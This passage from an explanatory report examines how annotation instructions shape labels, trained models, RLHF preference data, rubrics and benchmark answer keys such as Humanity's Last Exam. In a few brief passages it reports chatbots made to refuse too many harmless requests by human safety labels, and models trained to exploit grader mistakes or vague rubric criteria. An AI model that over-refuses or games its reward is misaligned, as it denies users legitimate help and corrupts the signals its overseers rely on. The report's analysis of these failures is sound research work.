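Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those giving their own opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Annotators given only a brief definition apparently rely on their own views, which fits Ross and colleagues' result. The prescriptive prompt, unlike the control prompt, also asked for objective judgments, but that one sentence is unlikely to explain such a large gap in agreement.

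Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, which makes the 94% agreement more impressive. But one careless vote can cause such a split, so some of the posts may not have been very contested.

The researchers also reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found that only five clearly followed one approach or the other. One dataset's criteria included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. This criterion leaves annotators to apply their own opinions, even though it looks like a rule, so the labels represent neither a consistent policy nor a proper survey of those opinions.

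The bus company could use either kind of label. If it plans to suspend abusive passengers' accounts, it needs a policy, such as "A message is abusive if it threatens or personally insults a member of staff. Swearing about a delay is not abusive." Under that policy, "silly cow" is abusive whatever the worker thinks of it. If the company wants to know which messages upset its drivers, it should ask drivers "Would this message upset you?" and expect their answers to differ. The opinions of crowdworkers who have never driven a bus would be much less useful.

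### Can detailed guidelines hide ambiguity?

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call it a myth that detailed guidelines help. They argue that more precise rules remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in. The requester also loses disagreement as a sign that a sentence is vague.

One example comes from a 2002 project on finding relationships in text, whose guidelines took more than a year to write and required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Annotators had to label her as located in the capital, although on one clear reading she had just left it. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree on a label that many readers would call wrong.

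Aroyo and Welty prefer simple instructions and many workers per sentence. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker said that antibiotics treat typhus. Another sentence only hinted at a treatment, describing the use of DDT against the insects that spread typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. Workers disagreed about that one, which shows that it is a poor training example.

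Their method also separates unusual opinions from careless work. Workers who often disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else are probably careless, because people who share a minority view will agree with each other. The method leaves out the least clear sentences before this check, so that nobody looks careless just because they were given many of them.

Aroyo and Welty support their claim about guidelines with examples, not with an experiment comparing short and long versions. The Lewinsky rule also seems wrong rather than too detailed, and a better rule could ask where the sentence places her at the time. But their objection holds for sentences that really have two readings, because any rule that picks one makes the text look clearer than it is.

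Röttger and colleagues make a case for prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply a policy rather than give their own opinions. Some datasets exist to apply a policy, and a platform can't fairly remove one post and leave up another just like it because two moderators have different tastes. An annotator who follows the policy while privately disagreeing with it isn't misleading the requester, who didn't ask for that opinion. If annotators' labels differ, someone misapplied the policy or the policy has a gap, and the requester can fix either. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which view the dataset encodes and challenge it. The risk is that whoever writes the guidelines will ignore minority views.

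The reply is convincing for policy datasets, but high agreement doesn't prove that annotators followed the policy. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and agreed on 511. Two of the paper's authors then checked those 511 against the guidelines and changed 120 of the labels (23.5%). Both annotators had put 57 of those 120 posts in the leftover category, although a rule about news reports placed them under social and political anxiety, presumably because both had missed or misread the rule.

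*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record both the label for each item and the guideline they used to choose it. A reviewer could then see, for example, that hardly anyone had used a rule about news reports.

The intended use therefore determines what to ask and how to interpret disagreement:

| Intended use | What to ask | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a policy | Does this item meet the criteria? | A mistake, or a gap in the policy |
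| Predicting how users will react | How do you react to this? | Users will react differently |
| Teaching a model to interpret text | What does this sentence express? | A mistake, or an ambiguous sentence |
| Writing a new policy | Should this be allowed, and why? | Where the policy will be controversial |

### Telling resolvable disagreements from lasting ones

HateXplain is a collection of social media posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. For 405 of 950 disputed test posts, the annotators all objected but disagreed on whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". The paper suggests that they had genuinely different thresholds, but guidelines that didn't explain how to tell the two labels apart could produce the same pattern.

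A requester can investigate by trying to remove the disagreement:

1. Several annotators label the items independently and give reasons.
2. Those who disagree discuss the item.
3. If the discussion reveals a missing rule, the requester decides what the rule should be and adds it.
4. New annotators label the items independently with the revised instructions.
5. The requester treats the disagreements that remain as probably lasting.

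Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied how 316 Mechanical Turk workers discussed cases they had labelled differently. Some workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others were shown a definition and judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Workers first labelled cases alone, and those who disagreed then explained their answers in group chats of two or three. Afterwards, each privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable".

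Across 308 groups, agreement was less likely when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the statistical model, if everyone in a group blamed taste, the odds of agreement were 0.12 times as high as if nobody did. For each of the other two reasons, the odds were just under a quarter as high. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

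Workers can't settle what the requester means by "sarcastic" through discussion alone, but the requester can settle it by adding a rule. Workers on the location task said the definition had helped them agree, while workers on the sarcasm task complained that they had no instructions on what counted as sarcasm. Even so, groups were not significantly less likely to agree about sarcasm than about locations.

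Discussion also made workers more accurate on the location task. Workers who only saw that others disagreed, or who only got a second chance to answer, did not improve significantly, although these comparison groups had only 26 and 24 people. When two workers faced one dissenter, the group settled on the majority's answer about half the time, so dissenters did not simply give in. But Schaekermann and colleagues had offered a 50-cent bonus for each case that the whole group answered correctly, which gave workers a reason to agree.

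Agreement after a discussion is also a poor test of a new rule. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), two annotators labelled 300 sentences from reviews of research papers, and discussion raised their kappa from 0.60 to 0.92. The project's annotators also agreed on a rule for separating assertive criticism from toxic criticism. A word is assertive if it falls outside the listed emotive categories and removing it would weaken the criticism. The rule may be good, but the 0.92 comes from two people who had already compared their answers, so labels from new annotators would test it better.

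Sometimes people still disagree after discussing the guidelines. For *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers labelled promotional adjectives in biomedical writing and settled most disputes by talking. They could not agree on "emerging" and "latest", and found their guidelines insufficient for these words. A rule about context might resolve even this disagreement, since "latest" can be a boast or just mean "most recent".

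*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines after a pilot with about 50 items, then had five annotators label each item independently. It treats the remaining disagreements as lasting, partly because all five annotators chose different labels for only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time, and an unclear rule is more likely to split annotators into two groups than five.

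Other disagreements follow directly from an earlier one, and *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, puts these in a separate category. For example, if two annotators differ on whether a comment is toxic, they may also differ on whom it attacks. Counting both would exaggerate how much they disagree.

Categories can also overlap. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, propose a check for this before the requester commits to one label per item. Annotators answer a yes-or-no question about each criterion instead of choosing a category. The requester then calculates:

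$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{items that fit two or more categories}}{\text{items that fit at least one category}}$$

The team tried this on sentences from commercial documents, which experts had wanted to sort by the kind of benefit each sentence described, such as efficiency or safety. Of the sentences that fit at least one category, nearly half fit more than one. Two annotators who chose different labels for such a sentence could both be right. The requester could remove this disagreement by allowing several labels or stating which category takes priority.

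The same answers show which criteria annotators disagreed on. Rair and colleagues look only at items for which at least some annotators said yes, because a criterion that rarely applies will have high overall agreement however vague it is. A split vote still doesn't show whether the wording is vague or the annotators have different opinions.

Annotators' later views of their own labels also suggest that many departures from the consensus on ambiguous items were deliberate interpretations, not slips. In the sentence-pair data that Chew and colleagues used, annotators explained their labels and, two months later, judged whether everyone's explanations, including their own, made sense. Ambiguous items produced far more departures from the consensus than clear items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The way the researchers identified ambiguous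 items may account for part of this pattern.

### Keeping every annotator's label

When a requester wants annotators' opinions, reducing them to a majority vote discards much of their value. Majority voting is still common, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) lists 48 hate-speech datasets that used it to settle disagreements. Judgments of helpfulness raise the same problem, since *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two chatbot preference datasets that attributed less than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error.

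Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition that used four datasets that kept every annotator's label, along with their ID, age and gender. In one dataset, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, which average to 1.25, a rating none of them gave. Competitors had to predict either the spread of answers or each person's answer.

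Collecting opinions still requires clear instructions. Annotators who don't know that the requester wants their own view may try to guess what most people would say. The instructions in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) tell annotators that no text has a single correct rating and that the researchers will use average ratings to train a model. They also invite comments about any problems. But their description of the scale is inconsistent, running from one to 100 in one sentence and including zero in the next.

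Averaging also discards the differences between people. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) calls an approach "weak" perspectivism if it considers several perspectives only during annotation, and "strong" if the model's output reflects them too.

The instructions should also specify whose reaction the annotator is reporting. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected 20 to 30 ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, from a pool of 637 people. Raters scored how harmful they found the content themselves and, separately, how harmful others would find it. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 for the personal question and 0.52 for the question about others. The gap between Black and White raters also narrowed, from 0.57 to 0.53. A single question, "Is this harmful?", would have mixed the two kinds of answer.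 Raters who didn't understand a cultural reference could choose "unsure" instead of guessing.

Five people trained on a safety policy had already rated each image. They had passed many images that the larger group found harmful, especially ones involving bias. Rastogi and colleagues count these as misses, which assumes the larger group's opinion is the right standard. The trained raters may have applied their policy correctly, in which case the policy needs attention. The researchers also knew nothing about the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of who applied it.

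Asking annotators to reflect on their own experience before rating can increase disagreement. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 Prolific workers rate veiled hate speech. Of these, 60 first discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot, which gave them a written summary to keep beside them as they rated. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.066 in this group and 0.111 in the other. Both values were very low because the researchers had written the posts to divide opinion. The chatbot group rated 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the other group.

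Munir and colleagues note that lower agreement would be a failure if a dataset were meant to apply one policy, but is the goal if it is meant to collect different perspectives. They acknowledge that some workers may have taken the conversation as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

Opinions are expensive to collect because three or five labels can't represent a population. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the spread of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters per item are needed to compare AI systems reliably. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number from 40 to 100 for a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

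Requesters who collect opinions also have to change their acceptance criteria. A worker who loses money for disagreeing with the majority will learn to hide unusual views. Rastogi and colleagues used separate attention checks to identify careless raters. They excluded these raters from the main results but kept the raters' answers in the dataset, so other researchers can check whether any of the excluded raters were dissenters.

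## Effects on trained models, preference data and benchmarks

In theory, a model averages out scattered mistakes in its training labels and learns the mistakes that annotators share. To see how much a task's design matters in practice, researchers have had different groups label the same items, varying either the task's layout or the question annotators answered, and trained a separate model on each group's labels. The evidence on chatbots and benchmarks comes mostly from case histories, in which poor instructions are a plausible but unproven cause of bad labels.

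### The same posts in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 US workers on Prolific label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All the workers read the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. Only the layout differed, and the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five. Three workers labelled each tweet in each layout.

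They then trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each layout. BERT is a small language model that developers often used for sorting text. They tested the models on 750 tweets held back from training, using labels from all five layouts. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" items and its accuracy on "no" items, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

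| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
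| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Changing the layout changed the share of each label by about seven percentage points and the accuracy of the resulting models by two or three. The layout that produced the best model for offensive language produced the worst one for hate speech, so no single layout delivered the two-point gain that Eckman and colleagues tell their students comes just from changing the instrument.

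Some of the difference in accuracy probably comes from each model's cut-off between "yes" and "no". Kern's team also measured how well the models ranked tweets, that is, how often they gave a hateful tweet a higher score than a harmless one. On that measure, the one-screen model for hate speech came first, up from fourth on accuracy, and the five models were within about one point of each other. A developer can change a model's cut-off after training without collecting new labels.

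Scores also depended on the layout used to collect the test labels. Models for offensive language scored below average on labels from the one-screen layout, while models for hate speech scored highest on those labels. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without changing the model, by collecting the test labels with a different layout. Models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others, which suggests that the layouts did not each lead to a distinct idea of hate speech.

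The models also agreed with each other more than the annotators did. For hate speech, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from different layouts and 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions. This pattern would be expected if each model had averaged out many of its annotators' mistakes.

The experiment's main weakness is that only one group of workers used each layout. Two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat, and the models trained on their labels would have differed slightly. Random assignment makes it safe to conclude that layout changed the labels, at least for the larger gaps, but it is harder to tell how much of a two-point gap between models is due to layout.

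Kern and colleagues couldn't tell why the one-screen layout produced the fewest labels in both categories. Workers may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them distinguish them too strictly. In the two-pass layouts, the team suspects fatigue, since workers gave each label less often when it came in the second pass.

This experiment kept the definitions the same, so it tested the effect of a task's form rather than the wording of its instructions. Wording can affect labels more, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts, but they did not compare models trained on the different labels. Balagopalan and colleagues did, and found that changing the question changed the models' predictions as well as the labels.

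### Later work on order and AI suggestions

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation from the same research group, reports that workers became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. It also reports early signs of a contrast effect, in which workers judged a tweet less hateful if the one before it had been worse. If every worker sees the tweets in the same order, these effects produce systematic errors, because the same tweets always come late or follow a more hateful one. Shuffling the order for each worker makes the errors closer to random, so a model can average them out.

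In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, participants checking an AI's suggestions missed more than two thirds of the errors that required understanding the task's rules to spot. If a company trained its next model on labels checked this way, the missed errors would go back into the training data with a human's approval. The experiment measured only the labels, so nobody knows how much the errors would worsen the model's performance.

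### How preferences become a score

Labels for chatbots usually work differently from labels for sorting tweets. An annotator reads a request and two or more answers, and says which answer is better. These preferences then train a reward model, a separate model that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

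1. Annotators write good answers to a sample of requests, and a language model learns to imitate them.
2. Annotators rank between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. The reward model learns to give winners higher scores than losers.
4. The chatbot practises on new requests. The reward model scores each answer, and the training adjusts the chatbot toward answers that score well.

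The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about annotators:

$$P(\text{annotator prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that an annotator would choose A about 73% of the time.

Training against these scores can turn a slight preference among annotators into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose the instructions don't mention length, and 55% of annotators prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. The reward model will learn to score long answers about 0.2 points higher. OpenAI's method penalises the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and with a penalty of strength $\beta$, ideal training would change the odds of a long answer as follows:

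$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Although the annotators were nearly indifferent between long and short answers, a chatbot that used to give both equally often will now give long ones 88% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the chatbot in the same direction.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI told annotators in 2022

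Two early projects differed in how much they instructed their labelers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a wide range of opinions would be as valuable as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task and revised them when they proved confusing or inconsistent.

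| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | A short pop-up. The helpfulness task also linked to a longer page with worked examples. | Detailed instructions for each task, revised during the project |
| Other guidance | A chat channel for about 30 regular workers | Initial training and a shared chat room |
| How the team chose its regular annotators | Mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were | By a test that included agreement with researchers |
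| Reported agreement | About 63%, between researchers and workers | 72.6% among the annotators who produced the training data, and 77.3% among a separate group |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreement figures measure different things, so the gap of ten points or more between them doesn't show that detailed instructions raised agreement by that much. Anthropic compared its workers with its own researchers, and OpenAI compared annotators with each other. Annotators who share a misreading will agree with each other more than they agree with the researchers.

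OpenAI also selected people partly for agreeing with its researchers, while Anthropic did not. But a separate OpenAI group that had not taken the screening test had higher agreement than the screened group, so screening is not the full explanation either.

The answers being compared may affect agreement between labelers the most. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how often researchers on one OpenAI project agreed about which of two summaries was better. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% when they had discussed the comparison first. Agreement among the same people, with the same understanding of the task, therefore varied by 15 points depending on which summaries they compared. Anthropic's workers held open-ended conversations with models that kept improving, and the team noticed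 that choosing between answers got harder as the conversations became more sophisticated.

Anthropic's project also provides some evidence that loose instructions can be good enough. Crowdworkers preferred the finished model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this.

Anthropic's instructions were only partly brief. The longer page told workers to check specific claims and to be very suspicious of any web link, because the model couldn't use the internet and often invented addresses. It gave a made-up price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta as an example of a terrible response. Workers still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. They may not have opened the instructions page, or may have read it but not clicked the links. The researchers say they did not expect much fact-checking,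 even though the instructions asked for it.

Another design choice in the harmlessness task probably did more damage. Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then pick the *more* harmful answer, which moved each conversation in a worse direction. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers pick the better answer. They did not test this by collecting data both ways.

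### When the requester changes the priorities

OpenAI's instructions had a different problem, which annotators could not have fixed by reading more carefully. Annotators were told to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since OpenAI cared most about those. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones used to evaluate the chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues did this knowingly, because the alternative was to decide when a chatbot should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

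The evaluation instructions show how hard it is to write a rule for such conflicts. Under these instructions, annotators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan. This is much more specific than "choose the better answer", but each annotator still has to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean.

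OpenAI also dropped a question that asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because it forced them to guess how someone would use the answer. The team replaced it with narrower questions that annotators could answer from the text itself, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

### A hotline in the wrong country

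Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a case in which instructions left out something important. Annotators at OpenAI were ranking answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

The annotators were evidently trying to help, and a US annotator might well see nothing wrong with the answer. Two years earlier, OpenAI's evaluation instructions had asked annotators to remember that users live in different countries, giving the example that "football" shouldn't mean American football. An annotator could follow that example and still not think of it when choosing a hotline. A rule for this case would be to prefer an answer that asks where the user is or points to help available in any country.

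Mu and colleagues say that underspecified instructions leave annotators to rely on their own biases, which can make a chatbot too cautious or judgmental. Correcting the problem afterwards often means paying for new labels. Their alternative was to write the desired behaviour as a set of simple statements and have a language model check each one. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the statements include:

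- The answer contains a short apology.
- The answer says clearly that the chatbot can't help.
- The answer criticises the user's request or values.

The first two are desirable and the third is not. The total score for an answer adds the checks to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is usually the checking model's probability that statement $i$ is true of the answer, and $w_i$ is the statement's weight.

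The team compared chatbots on a score that combines safety with usefulness, so a chatbot can't do well by refusing everything. The chatbot trained with rules scored 97.1, and one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. Even a chatbot trained only to be helpful, with no safety labels, scored 95.8. The human labels had evidently made the chatbot trained on them refuse too many harmless requests. If that chatbot had been perfectly safe, a score of 91.7 would mean it was useful on only about 85% of the requests it should have answered.

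This comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions, because the rule-based method simultaneously changed who did the judging, how specific the criteria were, and how the judgments entered the training. A fairer test would have given the same list of statements to human annotators. They might have done just as well, since Mu's team modelled the rules on instructions that researchers would write for people.

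### Why annotators prefer different answers

Clearer instructions will remove only some disagreements about chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) categorized the causes of annotators' disagreements over pairs of answers, using 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets. It then tested the categories on 50 more examples from each dataset.

Annotators often disagreed about how long an answer should be. Earlier research had found that annotators generally prefer long answers, but individuals varied a good deal. They also disagreed about how to organise an answer, what a vague request was asking for, and matters of taste, such as which of two poems was better. Refusals also often caused disagreement, both about whether an answer was better than a refusal and about which of two refusals was better.

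A requester could settle many disputes about length with one sentence, such as "If both answers are complete and correct, choose the shorter." That would make the labels more consistent but impose one taste on every user, including those who like a full explanation. A rule would make no sense for poems, but a company probably wants a single policy on refusals and should write it down.

Chew and colleagues suggest that requesters measure how errors vary, then clarify the items and instructions if the errors vary mostly between items, or keep each person's labels separate if they vary mostly between annotators. In their sentence-pair data, the result depended on what counted as an error. Errors varied more between items when the researchers compared each label with the consensus, but much more between annotators when they used each person's later opinion of their own label. The researchers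 conclude that the annotators had different but consistent interpretations.

That conclusion is tentative because there were only four annotators. A more basic limitation is that the method can mistake the effects of unclear instructions for real differences in perspective. If half of the bus company's workers read "urgent" as "angry" and half read it correctly, the labels will also vary by annotator in a stable way. A statistical model would represent this as two consistent points of view, even though the workers disagreed only because the company hadn't defined the word. The researchers acknowledge that shared guidelines or shared expertise could produce the same pattern.

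### Rubrics and written principles

Much of the newer work moves the hard decisions from the annotator to the person who writes the criteria. A rubric is a list of criteria for one answer or one kind of answer, usually with points for each criterion. A person or a language model scores the answer against the list, and the chatbot is trained to raise its total score. Developers use rubrics for work that software can't check against a single right answer, such as legal advice or a research report. *QUBRIC* (2026) designs the questions and the rubrics together.

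Specialists write many of these criteria. The checklists that Katya wrote for Mercor were effectively rubrics. The Reuters Institute interviewed Bettina Blass, a German journalist who spent a year and a half writing rules for a tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. Blass had to spell out things that any journalist knows, such as putting the most important facts first. People who know a job well often leave such things out of instructions because they no longer notice them.

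A vague criterion does more harm in a rubric than in ordinary instructions, because the chatbot is trained to score well on the rubric. Suppose the bus company trains a chatbot to answer passengers, and its rubric gives five points for the correct departure time, two for naming the stop and three for being "empathetic". If graders take "empathetic" to mean "apologises", they will give three points to an apology, and the chatbot will soon apologise to everyone, even passengers who only want to know when the last bus leaves.

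Written principles can be as vague as a poor rubric. *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2022 method, replaced human labels for harm with a short list of principles that a language model applied. One advantage is that outsiders can read and challenge the principles, which is hard to do with thousands of workers' intuitions. But Mu's team objects that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harm is. In the terms Laux and colleagues used for wheelchair access, such a principle is a standard, while OpenAI's list of statements is a set of rules.

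Graders can misapply even simple rules. Mu's team labelled 518 answers by hand and checked how often language models of four sizes agreed with them about whether each statement was true. The smallest model matched the researchers 44% of the time and the largest 94%. If there are five statements and the grader's errors are independent, a grader that is right 94% of the time on each statement will get all five right for only about 72% of answers. Errors that are not independent are more worrying, because a chatbot in training can learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time.

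The 94% also depends on the researchers' reading of the rules, since they wrote the answer key and used it to adjust the grader's instructions. A better test of how clear the rules are would use people who had not helped write them. Replacing the annotator with a model doesn't remove the effects of layout and wording. Eckman's team warns that language models share some human biases, including a preference for the first option on a list.

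### Checking the answers to Humanity's Last Exam

Instructions also affect the tests developers use to compare finished models. Question writers may copy the examples in their instructions, as Parmar and colleagues found, and reviewers may approve questions with wrong official answers.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool.

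Leading language models first tried each question for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected any that the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then gave feedback on the rest, and an organiser and an expert reviewer made the final decision. Under the reviewers' instructions, a question should be precise and have one objectively correct answer. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

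These instructions seem clear enough, but they asked for too little. A reviewer could follow them exactly, confirm that a question had a single definite answer, and approve it without checking whether the given answer was correct.

The difficulty filter made this omission much more costly. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer. If models can solve 80% of the sound questions, only 20% of the sound questions survive the filter. Models seldom give the official answer when it is wrong, so perhaps 95% of the faulty questions survive. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to:

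$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = 20\%$$

These numbers are invented, but any test that keeps only the questions models get wrong will collect faulty questions in this way. Reviewers of such a test need to check answers more thoroughly than reviewers of an ordinary one.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own AI research tools. It found published research that directly contradicted the official answer for 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. In response, Scale AI revised its paper and ran its own checks, from which it estimated an error rate of 18%.

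The two figures differ partly because they rest on different definitions of an error. FutureHouse's standard probably counts some sound questions as faulty, because a published paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong or describe slightly different conditions. Its figure also shouldn't be applied to the mathematics questions, where a reviewer can often verify an answer by working through the proof. But even an 18% error rate is high for a test meant to separate the best models from each other.

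Nobody has shown that the review instructions caused these errors. FutureHouse blames the incentives, because contributors could win money for questions that the models got wrong, and a model can be marked wrong either because the question is hard or because the answer key is incorrect. The filter and the short review probably both contributed. The organisers could have measured the effect of the instructions by telling a random half of the reviewers to find a source for every answer and comparing the two groups' error rates.

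### How wrong answers can reorder models

Wrong official answers do not always change which model comes first. Let $w$ be the share of questions with a wrong official answer, $a$ the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and $m$ the share of faulty questions on which it happens to give the wrong official answer. Its score is:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,a + w\,m$$

If two models match the wrong answers equally often, the better one still scores higher, and the gap between them only shrinks. The order can change when one model matches the wrong answers more often than the other. In this invented example, Model A is better at the sound questions and Model B gives more of the wrong official answers:

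| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on sound questions | 60% | 57% |
| Matches the official answer on faulty questions | 5% | 25% |
| Score if no official answers are wrong | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Score if 18% are wrong | 50.1% | 51.2% |
| Score if 29% are wrong | 44.1% | 47.7% |

Model B overtakes Model A once about 13% of the official answers are wrong. Adding more questions of the same quality would only make the misleading scores more precise.

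A model might match a test's wrong answers because it saw the questions and official answers during training, or because it learned the same popular misconception as the person who wrote the question. On tests that crowdworkers label, it may have learned the workers' misreading from training labels collected with the same instructions.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 82%. Any model that scores higher must be giving some of the wrong answers, so a developer who keeps raising the score past 82% is training the model to make mistakes.

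## Testing and repairing instructions

People who write instructions often miss the gaps in them because they already know what they meant, so most repair methods involve giving the draft to someone else. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) reviewed why researchers pilot their crowdsourcing tasks. In 59% of the papers, the reasons concerned task design, but only 14 papers (8.2%) mentioned improving the instructions. Other researchers may have revised their instructions without reporting it, since authors often gave few details.

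### Launching a few samples first

Prototype tasks are the simplest method. The requester posts the draft task with a small set of items, and three to seven workers try it and fill in a feedback form. The requester reads their answers and comments, revises the task and posts the remaining items. Gaikwad and colleagues built prototype tasks into Daemo, a crowdsourcing marketplace that required them for every new task.

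In one experiment, revised tasks produced better results than the original designs. Testing and revising a task takes only a few workers' pay, a short delay and some of the requester's time.

The weakness is that workers can report only the problems that come up in the few items they see, as Manam and Quinn (2018) point out in *WingIt*. Suppose 2% of the invented bus company's messages are about lost property, which its instructions don't mention. Ten random messages have an 18% chance of including at least one of these, 50 have a 64% chance, and about 150 have a 95% chance.

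### Sending workers to find the hard cases

Find-Resolve-Label, which Pradhan and colleagues tested with their dog pictures, doesn't wait for hard cases to turn up by chance:

1. **Find.** Workers read a draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search the web for a picture that it doesn't settle. They give the picture a short tag, such as "toy dog".
2. **Resolve.** The requester picks the useful pictures and marks each one as a yes or a no.
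3. **Label.** Software adds these decisions to the instructions, and workers label the data. If a sample of the results is still poor, the requester repeats the first two steps.

Workers found cases the researchers had not thought of. One sent a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also covers small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a television personality called Dog the Bounty Hunter, which the team at first mistook for spam.

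To measure the gain, the team created six tasks from three questions about dogs, each with two possible meanings. Nine workers labelled each of 40 images under each set of instructions. The last column of the table covers the task in which the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs.

| What workers saw besides the question | Average accuracy, six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes counted |
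|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ambiguous pictures, with the requester's decisions | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Only the tags of those pictures, with the decisions | 89.3% | 91.0% |
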